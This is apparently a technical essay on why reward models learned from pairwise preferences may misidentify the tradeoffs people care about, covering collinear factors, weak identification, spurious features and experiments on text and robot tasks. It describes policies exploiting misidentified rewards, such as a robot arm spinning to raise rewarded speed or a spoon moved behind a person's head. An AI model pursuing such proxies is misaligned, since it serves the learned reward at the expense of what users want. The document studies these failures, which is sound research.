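A more flexible reward function makes the problem worse. Suppose every response in the data has p = c, where c is correctness and p is polish. The data manifold, the region of factor space where the labelled responses lie, is then a straight line. Let the true reward be 2c, and let h be any function that is constant on this line. Adding h to the true reward changes the reward of every response in the data by the same amount, so every reward gap stays the same and the new reward fits the data exactly as well.

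Adding the bonus t(p − c) to 2c gives the linear rewards from the example, with weights (2 − t, t). But h can also be 5(p − c)², which is zero on the line and grows quickly away from it. A response with c = 1 and p = 3 has a true reward of 2. With this bonus its reward is 22, while a response scoring 10 on both factors gets only 20. Labels from the line fit this reward as well as they fit the true one.

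The argument works for a data manifold of any shape. It only requires h to take equal values at the two responses in each compared pair, so h can also differ from prompt to prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the corresponding positive result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the true reward is among the candidates, minimising the loss with unlimited data recovers the true preference probabilities for the kinds of pairs that people compare, but the guarantee does not extend to other pairs.

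Calculus shows what this means for the tradeoff. Suppose the responses lie along a curve, and let s mark the position along it. As s increases, the reward changes at the rate

dr/ds = (∂r/∂c)(dc/ds) + (∂r/∂p)(dp/ds)

The comparisons determine the left-hand side, and the shape of the curve gives dc/ds and dp/ds. That leaves one equation for two unknowns, the rates at which the reward changes with correctness alone and with polish alone. The tradeoff is the ratio of those two rates, so the data do not determine it. On the line p = c, for instance, the equation says only that the two rates add up to 2. (In general, a manifold with m dimensions gives m equations at each point, however many factors there are.)

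The same result holds in ordinary regression. A regression coefficient normally estimates how the outcome changes when one predictor changes and the others stay fixed, but collinear predictors never change that way in the data. *Regression on manifolds* (Aswani, Bickel and Tomlin, 2011) describes such predictors as lying on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The data can be used to estimate how the outcome changes along the manifold, but not perpendicular to it. The paper's method penalizes the perpendicular part of the coefficients, which makes the estimate stable and unique but adds no evidence about what lies off the manifold.

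### Curved data and the assumption of linearity

If the manifold is curved, a linear reward can satisfy the rank condition even though the responses vary along only one dimension. Suppose polish is always the square of correctness, p = c², and the data include responses with factor values (c, p) of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The last two differ from the first by (1, 1) and (2, 4), which span the plane because neither is a multiple of the other.

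If the true reward is 2c, 88% of people prefer the second response to the first and 98% prefer the third to the first. These shares correspond to reward gaps of 2 and 4, so the weights must satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = 2 and 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 4

The only solution is (2, 0). The linear model gives the right answer, and more labels make it more precise.

However, the reward 2√p equals 2c at every point on the curve. If people actually cared about polish and their reward were 2√p, the labels would be identical and the linear model would still return (2, 0). Its standard errors would also shrink as the labels accumulated, so the wrong answer would look increasingly certain. The two rewards differ off the curve. For example, if one response has c = 1 and p = 4 and another has c = 2 and p = 1, the reward 2c gives them 2 and 4 and predicts that 12% of people will prefer the first. The reward 2√p gives them 4 and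 2 and predicts 88%.

The result depends on the scale that the developer uses for polish. Suppose the developer scores polish as q = √p instead, which keeps all responses in the same order. The responses now lie on the straight line q = c, so the weights of a reward that is linear in c and q cannot be identified. The responses and labels are the same as before. The assumption that reward is linear in p, rather than in √p, had made the weights identifiable.

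Data can sometimes provide evidence against a linear reward. Along the curve, any linear reward has the form w₁c + w₂c², so if the true reward rose as c³, a linear model would eventually fit poorly. But a good fit does not favor a linear reward over the many non-linear rewards that agree with it everywhere on the curve.

The assumed shape of the noise affects the ratios between reward gaps, so it also affects these weights. If we assumed normal noise, vote shares of 88% and 98% on those two pairs would imply weights of about 1.31 and −0.13, and polish would appear slightly harmful. A third kind of pair could expose a wrong assumption about the noise. For responses with factor values (2, 4) and (1, 1), the logistic model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first, while the normal model predicts about 82%.

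Pukdee and colleagues define the *connectivity degree*, which makes the role of such assumptions explicit. For any two candidate rewards, they divide the average squared disagreement about reward gaps in the training pairs by how much the rewards' difference varies across the test responses for each prompt. The connectivity degree is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. For linear rewards it reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, but it also applies to neural networks. If the training responses lie on the curve and the test responses spread out around it, the connectivity degree is positive when the candidates are exactly the linear rewards, but adding 2√p to the candidates makes it zero, even with the same data.

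Economists face the same problem when they estimate demand. *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (2022) notes that functional forms make up for variation that a sample lacks and that identification would otherwise need. Its own results keep only limited structure, and they mainly require variation in as many dimensions as there are prices and quantities to explain. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) studies yes-or-no choices, and keeps a linear formula but drops the assumption about the noise. It then requires a version of the rank condition and one variable that can take any real value, whatever the values of the others. The second requirement would fail if people judged single responses on the curve as acceptable or not, because the correctness of a response fixes its polish.

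Developers who train a neural network as a reward model don't usually assume that reward is linear in correctness and polish. Without that assumption, the network's scores for responses off the curve depend on its inductive bias.

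## When factors are strongly but not perfectly correlated

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that has to learn to pick up boxes large enough to store toys. In every comparison a person prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so a reward for redness fits the choices as well as a reward for size. Suppose instead that in 100 of 10,000 comparisons the large box is blue and the small one is red, and that the person always prefers the larger box. A reward for size then predicts every choice and a reward for redness predicts 99% of them, so the data favor the right reward, but only because of those 100 comparisons.

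This is an example of *weak identification*. The rank condition holds, so unlimited data would determine the weights. But the pairs rarely differ, or differ only slightly, in the direction that determines the tradeoff, so a dataset of ordinary size leaves the tradeoff uncertain.

### What comparisons reveal about each weight

*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can determine the parameters of a model. For a linear reward under the Bradley-Terry model, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it as

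information = sum over all pairs of p(1 − p) · ΔzΔzᵀ

where p is the probability that the first response wins. The result is a matrix. When there are many comparisons, its inverse is the covariance matrix of the errors in the fitted weights, so more information means smaller errors.

The term p(1 − p) is largest, at ¼, when both responses are equally likely to win, and it approaches zero when the outcome is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compare the second case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

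If all the reward gaps are small, every p is close to ½, and n pairs give information of about (n/4)Σ, where Σ is again the average of ΔzΔzᵀ. Now take two factors whose differences average zero, have a variance of one and have a correlation of ρ. The diagonal entries of Σ are then 1 and the other two are ρ. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + ρ, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − ρ. A change along (1, 1) alters the sum of the weights and leaves their difference alone, while a change along (1, −1) does the opposite. So the information about the sum and the information about the difference are in the ratio

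(1 + ρ) : (1 − ρ)

The standard errors are √(8/(n(1 + ρ))) for the sum and √(8/(n(1 − ρ))) for the difference. As ρ approaches 1, the standard error of the difference grows without limit, while that of the sum hardly changes.

| Correlation ρ | Information about the sum, relative to the difference | Pairs needed to estimate the difference, relative to ρ = 0 | Share of conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
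| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.63 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 10 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 100 | 4.5% |

Suppose the true weights are ¼ and ¾, and a developer has 10,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.9. The standard error is about 0.02 for the sum and 0.09 for the difference. The developer would know the sum to within about 4%, but a typical 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.68 to −0.32. The tradeoff, whose true value is 3, could be anywhere from about 2 to 5.

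These figures assume small reward gaps. With weights of ¼ and ¾, some gaps are large enough to lower the ratio at ρ = 0.9 from 19 to about 13.5. The ratio falls because pairs in which one response is much better on both factors have predictable outcomes and so provide less information about the sum, not because the data provide more information about the difference.

The precision of the estimate of w₁ − w₂ depends on how much the pairs vary along (1, −1), which is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ in this example. The correlation alone doesn't determine this variation. Doubling every factor difference leaves the correlation unchanged but quadruples the information, as long as the reward gaps stay small.

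Errors in measuring the factors can make exact non-identification look like weak identification, a danger Frisch saw in economic data. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ in correctness by exactly as much as they differ in polish, but a developer scores each factor with small, independent errors of the same size. The measured correlation might be 0.99, and the smallest eigenvalue would be positive. Because both scores measure the common difference equally well, a model fitted to them with unlimited data would give them equal weight, whether people cared only about correctness or only about polish. More labels would shrink the standard errors, but the relative weights would still be unrelated to the true tradeoff.

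### Conflict pairs and held-out accuracy

The last column of the table comes from a formula in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. If factor differences follow a normal distribution, the share of conflict pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

To derive it, let ε be a standard normal variable that is independent of Δz₁, and write

Δz₂ = ρΔz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

This gives Δz₂ a variance of one and a correlation of ρ with Δz₁. Now plot each pair as a point with coordinates Δz₁ and ε. Because the two are independent and normal with equal variance, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. If it lies at distance R and angle φ, then Δz₁ = R cos φ and Δz₂ = R cos(φ − α), where α is the angle whose cosine is ρ. As φ goes once round the circle, the two cosines have opposite signs on two arcs, each of width α. The share of conflict pairs is therefore 2α/360, with α in degrees. At a correlation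 of 0.9, α is 25.8 degrees and the share is 14%. (The formula above is the same result in radians, since arccos ρ = π/2 − arcsin ρ.)

As the correlation rises, the information about the difference shrinks faster than the share of conflict pairs. Between correlations of 0.9 and 0.99, the share falls by a factor of about three, but the information falls by a factor of ten. The remaining conflicts also become smaller, and a pair in which one response is slightly more truthful but slightly worse at following instructions reveals little about the tradeoff.

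The share of conflict pairs limits how much a wrong tradeoff can reduce held-out accuracy. Suppose the labels are noiseless and people care only about truthfulness, but the reward model puts all its weight on instruction following. The model is then wrong on every pair where the factors conflict and on no others. Its held-out accuracy is 72% at a correlation of 0.63, 86% at 0.9 and 95.5% at 0.99, even though it gives truthfulness no weight.

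The same limit applies whenever the true and learned rewards both have nonnegative weights, since they can then disagree only on conflict pairs. When the learned weights are less extremely wrong, the model ranks fewer pairs wrongly. If the true weights are ¼ and ¾ and the model has learned equal weights, it ranks only 3.6% of all pairs wrongly at a correlation of 0.9, but those are a quarter of the conflict pairs.

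Noise in the labels makes such mistakes even harder to detect. For a pair with a reward gap of ½, 62% of people choose the better response. A model that ranks this pair correctly matches 62% of the labels, and one that ranks it wrongly matches 38%, so the mistake lowers accuracy on that pair by 24 percentage points, compared with 100 if there were no noise. Mistakes about the tradeoff tend to occur on pairs with small reward gaps like this one, because one response's advantage on one factor nearly cancels its disadvantage on the other.

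If a learned weight can be negative, the limit no longer applies, as the earlier example of weights (3, −1) showed.

### What a guarantee on the error covers

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues that the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n also holds when the factors are strongly correlated. In full, their Lemma 3.1 concerns a linear reward with k known features, where both the features and the weights have bounded length. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

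√((ŵ − w)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w)) ≤ C · √((k + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here C is a constant, I is the identity matrix, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and γ is a lower bound on p(1 − p). Σ is invertible whenever the correlation is below 1, and the bound then also holds with λ = 0.

With λ = 0, the left-hand side is (ŵ − w)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w), the average of ((ŵ − w)·Δz)² over the training pairs. This is the average squared error in the model's predicted reward gaps for those pairs. If few pairs differ in some direction, errors in that direction hardly affect the average.

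For the two factors with unit variance, let s be the error in the sum of the weights and d the error in their difference. Multiplying out the expression gives

(ŵ − w)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w) = ½(1 + ρ)s² + ½(1 − ρ)d²

Suppose there are enough data for the bound to guarantee that the square root of this quantity is at most 0.1. At a correlation of 0.9, the sum is then accurate to within about 0.10, but the difference may be off by as much as 0.45. At 0.99, the difference may be off by as much as 1.4. If the true difference is −½, the guarantee allows estimates from about −1.9 to 0.9, so it does not establish which factor matters more.

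The error d is also the error in the predicted reward gap between two responses when one is a point more truthful but a point worse at following instructions. A model can therefore satisfy the bound easily and still be badly wrong about such a pair.

With a positive λ, an error in any direction increases the left-hand side, but the term λB² on the right grows too. In a direction in which no pair differs, the left-hand side is √λ times the error, while the right-hand side is at least C√λ · B. Dividing both sides by √λ leaves a guarantee that the error is at most some multiple of B, which adds nothing useful to the assumption that the weight vector's length is at most B.

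The estimate for each direction depends on the number of pairs that differ in it, which need not grow with the size of the dataset. Zhu and colleagues construct an extreme case with four possible responses and three features. Of the n comparisons, all but one involve the same two responses, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison gives any information about the first feature, whose true weight is −1. The worse response wins that comparison about 27% of the time, and when it does, the fitted weight is positive. With enough data on the repeated pair, a policy that picks the highest-scoring response will then usually choose one that is at least a full point worse than the best. The chance of this mistake does not shrink to zero, however many times people compare the repeated pair.

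### The UltraFeedback experiment

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlation affects a reward model that reads text. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and model responses, with each response scored for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following. They selected four training sets of 15,000 response pairs each from a large pool. Each set had a different correlation, ranging from 0 to 0.9, between how much the paired responses differed in truthfulness and how much they differed in instruction following.

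Labels computed from the reward with weights of ¼ and ¾ replaced the original preferences. The response with the higher reward was always labeled as preferred, and ties were broken at random. The reward model's input was a numerical summary of each prompt and response, not the scores. Llama-3-8B, a language model whose own weights stayed fixed, produced the summary, and a small neural network learned to turn it into a reward.

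Each trained model then faced two tests of 15,000 fresh pairs. In one, the correlation matched the training set. The other contained only conflict pairs, which gave it a correlation of −0.8. The researchers trained three models at each correlation and reported these average accuracies, with uncertainties of 0.1 or 0.2 points:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy on conflict pairs | Gap |
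|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

Conflict pairs are harder in themselves, so accuracy on them is 4.8 points lower than on the matching test even without correlation in training. The drop within each column is therefore a fairer measure of correlation's effect. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on conflict pairs but only 1.7 points on the matching test.

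Across UltraFeedback, the correlation between truthfulness and instruction following is 0.63. This is close to the 0.6 in the third row, where accuracy on conflict pairs was 4.8 points lower than at a correlation of 0. The comparison is only approximate, because the paper's 0.63 is the correlation between the two scores across the dataset, whereas the experiment varied the correlation between their differences within pairs. These two correlations can differ widely, as the example of correctness and polish showed. Still, the figure suggests that developers can lose accuracy in this way with an ordinary dataset.

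The paper calls the loss a statistical problem "rather than a fundamental identifiability failure" and describes perfect correlation as unrealistic. It attributes the loss to a scarcity of conflict pairs, which makes the estimated weights more variable and more sensitive to outliers.

That explanation seems incomplete. If the scores were roughly normal, even the training set with a correlation of 0.9 would have contained about 2,000 conflict pairs, all correctly labelled apart from the ties. If the model had received the two scores directly, those pairs should have been more than enough to estimate a single ratio, and accuracy on the conflict test should have been close to perfect. Yet no model scored above 70% on either test. Most of the errors must therefore come from the difficulty of recognising truthfulness and instruction following in the text, or from ties that nobody could predict.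 The experiment shows that correlation in the training pairs makes a text-based reward model worse on conflict pairs, but not how much of the loss comes from misjudging the tradeoff and how much from failing to separate the two factors.

### Telling two kinds of user apart

Another experiment started from two known rewards, and the only unknown was which one a person had. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical population in which half the users always choose the more helpful response and the other half always choose the more honest one. The task is to guess from a single choice which kind of user made it.

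If the more helpful response is also the more honest one, both kinds of user choose it, and the guess is no better than a coin toss. If the factors conflict, the choice settles the matter. The lowest possible error rate is therefore half the share of pairs that do not conflict. For normally distributed scores this is

¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The error rate is zero when the correlation is −1, because every pair conflicts. It is 25% when the scores are uncorrelated, 36% at a correlation of 0.63 and 43% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 it reaches 50%, because the choice then provides no information.

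Several choices help only if at least one pair conflicts. If a share c of pairs conflict on average, the probability that none of m independent pairs conflicts is (1 − c)ᵐ. The guess is then wrong half the time, so the error rate is ½(1 − c)ᵐ. Reducing it to 5% takes 4 choices if the scores are uncorrelated, 15 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. This is an easy version of the problem of learning a reward, because there are only two candidates, they rank every conflict pair differently, and users never make mistakes. Distinguishing a tradeoff of 3 from a tradeoff of 2 takes more data, because those two rewards also rank many conflict pairs the same way.

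Kobalczyk and colleagues then trained a neural network to infer a user's reward from a few of that user's choices. In their synthetic data, each response was represented by two numbers, its helpfulness and its honesty. They trained four versions of the network on data with correlations of −1, −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so that about 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the training pairs conflicted. When given a single choice by a new user, all four versions had error rates close to the lowest possible, although the error rose with the correlation in the training data. So a model that receives the factors directly can learn well even when only a small share of its training pairs conflict.

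The results were worse on text. The researchers repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback responses, using helpfulness and honesty scores to decide what each user would choose, but giving the network only representations of the text. Networks performed significantly better when 75% or 100% of the training pairs conflicted than when 50% did. Yet 50%, the share that uncorrelated, normally distributed scores would produce, had been enough for nearly optimal performance on the synthetic data. The text dataset was larger, with 28,763 training pairs against 10,000, but its networks had to learn to recognize helpfulness and honesty from 4,096 numbers per response, using only users' choices.

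## When the factors must themselves be learned

A language reward model receives text, not separate scores for factors such as correctness and polish. It turns the text into a few thousand numbers, called its *representation* of the response, and computes the reward from them. Training has to find in these numbers whatever people were judging. The representation may lack something people care about, include something they don't care about, or merge two factors into one.

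### Missing, extra and merged factors

Suppose people care only about correctness, and differences in correctness and polish have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If the representation records polish but not correctness, the learned reward uses polish as a stand-in for correctness. When reward gaps are small, the fitted weight on polish is about 90% of the weight correctness should have had. This is omitted-variable bias, and more labels make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

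More often, a network learns to measure correctness, but imprecisely. Suppose it measures polish exactly, and correctness with a random error half as large as a typical difference. With unlimited data, the fitted reward then gives 43% of correctness's true weight to correctness and 51% to polish, because polish helps predict the part of correctness that the network measures incorrectly. If one response is a point more correct and the other a point more polished, this reward slightly favors the polished one, even though 14% of the training pairs were conflict pairs whose labels reflected what people wanted. Without the correlation, the same error would lower the weight on correctness to 80% of its true value and leave the weight on polish at zero. This effect may explain part of the loss in the UltraFeedback experiment, where the network had to recognize both factors in text.

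Polish here is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts people's choices without influencing them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) traces reliance on such features to two properties of the comparisons. Winning responses may have more of the feature on average, and differences in the feature may correlate with differences in what people care about. More pairs from the same distribution change neither property, so the paper concludes that the reliance persists even with unlimited data. But if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the representation records everything they care about exactly, the rank condition still guarantees that the spurious weight shrinks to zero as the data grows. The reliance persists when one of these assumptions fails, for example when the network represents correctness inaccurately.

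Merging two factors can do more damage than misreading them. If the representation records only the sum of correctness and polish, every linear reward computed from it gives them equal weights, even if all the training pairs are conflict pairs and so identify the tradeoff between them.

Real representations often mix factors without completely losing the distinction between them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a warning to the better of two responses and a note to the worse one saying it was helpful and safe. The reward model then sometimes preferred the worse response. The features behind these reversals were hard to separate from other features in the model's internal state. Separating them became much easier when a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrote that state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

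### Conditions for predicting choices between unseen responses

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when the choices people have made can predict their choices between responses that nobody has compared. They treat this as a problem of causal inference, which estimates, for example, how a patient would have done on a drug they never took. Here the "treatment" is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′. Each person has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every such set of texts, but the data include it only for the texts they saw. Four conditions together are enough to predict the rest.

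*Consistency* means that the recorded label is the choice the person would make if shown exactly the recorded texts. It fails if the labeling interface cuts off long responses, because people then judge different texts from the ones in the dataset.

*No unobserved confounding* means that nothing hidden influences both which texts a person sees and what that person prefers. The condition concerns who judges the texts, not what the texts contain. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer detailed answers for professional reasons. Their votes for jargon aren't evidence of what a lay reader would choose. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the link between a rater's background and the texts they see.

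*Latent sufficiency* is the assumption that a list of factors determines the reward, so two responses with the same factor values get the same reward even if their wording differs. The list has to include properties of the prompt, such as the type of task, unless these add the same amount to every response's reward.

*Latent positivity* requires every combination of factor values, for the prompt and both responses, to have some chance of occurring. It fails if complete answers are never concise, or if questions about work always get formal replies. The condition could not realistically be met if it applied to every combination of texts rather than factor values.

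If all four conditions hold, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | z_x, z, z′]

where z_x stands for the prompt's factors and z and z′ for those of the two responses. To predict the vote on an unseen pair, a developer can therefore average the votes on pairs with the same factor values.

According to the paper, these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Latent positivity is much stronger than the rank condition because the theorem assumes nothing about how factors combine into a reward. Suppose correctness and polish each have three levels, which gives nine kinds of response to a given type of prompt. Positivity then requires people to compare all 36 pairs of different kinds. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, comparing eight well-chosen pairs can link all nine kinds and reveal their relative rewards. If the reward is also linear in the two levels, two well-chosen pairs are enough. But if either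 assumption is wrong, predictions for the pairs that weren't compared may be wrong.

Differences between labelers can also supply missing information. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) consider labelers whose rewards depend linearly on different sets of factors. If the labelers all consider every factor that should count, no irrelevant factor sways them all, and their weights vary enough, then their rewards determine the factors that should count, up to a reversible transformation. The method cannot remove a bias that all labelers share, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from a legitimate preference.

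Another theorem by Ng and colleagues shows that when developers can measure the irrelevant property directly, as they can with length, they can recover the factors that are statistically independent of it. But if thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness is not independent of length, so a reward model built on the recovered factors would lose thoroughness, a real merit, along with length.

The theorem of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar is hard to apply to text because it assumes that the factors, and the way to compute them, are already known. Developers have to learn both, since they can't list every property that might matter and score each response on it. If they leave out a cause, they get omitted-variable bias. If training finds the factors without such scores, it may pick up spurious features instead.

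### When raters' objectives depend on the prompt

HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. The helpfulness part contains mostly requests for assistance, and raters chose the more helpful response. The harmlessness part contains prompts meant to elicit harmful behavior, and the response labeled as preferred is the more harmless one. The original labels therefore don't show which response to a harmful prompt a rater would find more helpful.

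Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of the dataset, in which synthetic labels also judge each pair by the other objective. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, each with equal numbers for the two objectives. The share of pairs in which the objective matched the type of prompt ranged from 50%, where the prompt type carries no information about the objective, to 100%, as in the original data. They then compared three reward models, all of which received the rater's objective and a numerical summary of the text from Llama-3-8B:

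- The base model fed the summary and the objective into a single network.
- The multihead model first computed a shared representation of the text, and then scored it with a separate output layer for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the objective from the shared representation, and training altered the representation to make that guess harder. The purpose was to remove information about the prompt type, which the model might otherwise mistake for a cause of the preference.

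Each model then predicted labels for fresh pairs in which the objective did not match the prompt type:

| Matching pairs in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the objective always matched the prompt type in training, no model did much better than chance on mismatched pairs. An ordinary held-out test would not have shown this, because it would have contained only matching pairs. On matching pairs, the base model scored 64.1% and the adversarial model 68.4%, so a developer would have chosen the adversarial model, which did worst on mismatched pairs.

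With 10% of mismatched pairs in training, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points on the mismatched test, while the base model gained only 1.0. So the adversarial model benefited more from a little overlap, but it still needed that overlap. Accuracy on matching pairs fell slightly as the share of mismatched pairs rose, to 66.3% for the adversarial model at 50%. This drop is expected, since that training set contained only half as many matching pairs.

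The experiment probably overstates how well the models would perform in practice, because they were given each rater's objective, and someone who picks one of two answers in a chat window doesn't usually say why. The labels in the mismatched test are also synthetic, so the test measures agreement with those labels rather than with people asked to apply the other objective.

### High test accuracy and poor behavior

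In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards and then trained policies on them. They call their work the first systematic study of this failure in preference learning. They used simulated robot tasks in which the true reward is a known formula. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

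To produce comparisons, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of 324 recordings according to the true reward and trained a small neural network to predict the labels. They then trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps, and another on the true reward for comparison. These are averages over three runs:

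| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | True return, policy trained on learned reward | True return, policy trained on true reward | Success rates of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

A poor policy might only mean that reinforcement learning had failed to maximise the learned reward. To check this, the researchers scored both policies with the learned reward. The worse policy scored higher in all three tasks, so the fault was in the learned reward, not the optimisation. In Feeding, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the much better policy scored 124.

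The Feeding model had all the information it needed, including the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, where moving it towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The network learned a reward that keeps rising in that direction even past the mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored higher than one that delivered the food. Latent sufficiency held, but latent positivity nearly failed because few recordings showed the spoon past the mouth.

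A simulated running robot called HalfCheetah was an exception. With only 780 comparisons the learned reward again favored a worse policy, but with 52,326 it correctly ranked the better policy higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs. (The policy trained on that reward still performed poorly, but this time the fault lay with reinforcement learning.)

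### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then tested what might make the problem worse. In Reacher, eight of the reward model's 13 inputs, such as the speeds of the joints, had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it performed. With all of them present, the arm folded up and spun. High speeds had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight, and spinning let the policy raise the speed far beyond anything in the data. In Feeding, removing the distractors didn't help, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon, which does affect the true reward.

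The researchers also made the labels less reliable in four ways. They drew choices from the Bradley-Terry model, discounted the earlier parts of a recording, skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad, or flipped 10% of the labels at random. Bradley-Terry noise, which made only about 3% of labels wrong, and skipping both left test accuracy at least as high as with perfect labels, but produced far worse policies. The result that the sizes of reward gaps can be inferred from noisy choices doesn't apply here, because it assumes exact vote shares are known, but each pair had only one label.

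Comparing the reward functions helps explain why test accuracy was misleading. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards on a chosen set of situations, with zero meaning that they are equivalent. In Feeding, the reward learned from Bradley-Terry labels was closer to the true reward on the training recordings (0.136) than the reward learned from perfect labels (0.165). In the situations that the trained policies reached, it was further from the true reward (0.164, compared with 0.130). Similarly, in another test, a larger network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training distribution but was further from it on the policy's distribution.

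Hiding a cause from the reward model did the most obvious damage. When the Feeding reward model could not observe what happened to the food, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and its success rate was 4%. In the same comparison, a reward model that observed everything led to a success rate of 97%. Results varied considerably between set-ups, however, and the Feeding model in the main experiment led to a success rate of only 60% even though it also observed all the causes. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even when it could not observe the food, so the robot could do the task without the information that the reward model needed to learn it.

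In Itch Scratching, a scratch requires contact with the right spot, some movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network received all the measurements needed to work this out, but training never produced a policy that scratched, even when the researchers added data, enlarged the network or removed distractors. Performance improved dramatically when they added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. Factual correctness in text may be a similar case, since a prompt and response may contain everything needed to check a claim, but the check may still be hard to learn.

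Finally, the researchers tried collecting data as the policy changed. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new recordings from the latest policy, labelled comparisons that included them, and trained both the reward model and the policy further. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's test error remained very low.

### Failures that vary from run to run

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a less resource-intensive test of the same problem with six tasks. In three of them, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good recordings end with the agent standing at the goal, so still water predicts success, even though the water settles wherever the agent stops. In the other three tasks,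 the position or color of the goal is misleading. For example, the keys an agent must fetch are usually yellow in training but can be any color in the test.

The data came from policies at three skill levels. Chen and colleagues limited low-return recordings to 10% of the data, because failures are expensive to collect in many real settings. In the water tasks, this also limits recordings of an agent standing still in the wrong place, the ones that would show that still water is not the goal.

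For the simpler tasks, the standard method learned from 300 comparisons. It failed in six of 25 runs that differed in their random seeds, typically by rewarding the spurious feature. In the successful runs, it learned a reward that led the agent to the goal. The paper's own method, which chooses informative recordings and ranks them, failed in two of 25 runs, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

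More comparisons helped on the task that Chen and colleagues used to test their effect. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, but results became consistent with 1,500, as one would expect with weak identification. In the three main tasks of Tien and colleagues, by contrast, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 did not produce a good reward.

### Tests on text

Ng and colleagues found the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data in reward models that read text. In their first dataset, each question includes the user's tentative answer, which may be right or wrong. They inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." before 80% of the correct answers to users who were right and 20% of the wrong answers to users who were wrong. They then used BERT, an older language model, to convert the text into a numerical summary, and trained a small network to predict reward from that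 summary. As they changed how often the phrase accompanied a correct answer in the test data, accuracy fell as low as 47%, slightly below the 49% achieved by assigning rewards at random.

For the second dataset, they turned shoe reviews into comparisons in which the preferred response correctly names the review's sentiment. In training, all the positive reviews were about color and all the negative ones about size, so a reward based on topic fitted the labels as well as one based on sentiment. When this association changed, the plain reward model's accuracy was 31% at worst, which is so far below chance that it means the model had largely learned the topic. These tests cover only the reward model, whereas Tien and colleagues also showed how a policy behaves under the wrong reward.

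### What simulated preferences can show about human ones

Most of the labels in these experiments came from a formula, an answer key or an artificial rule. This lets researchers measure how much true reward a policy loses, which they can do only if they know the true reward. It also lets them add a distractor or a labeling error while keeping everything else the same. The failures that Tien and colleagues found occurred with perfect labels, so careless or inconsistent raters did not cause them.

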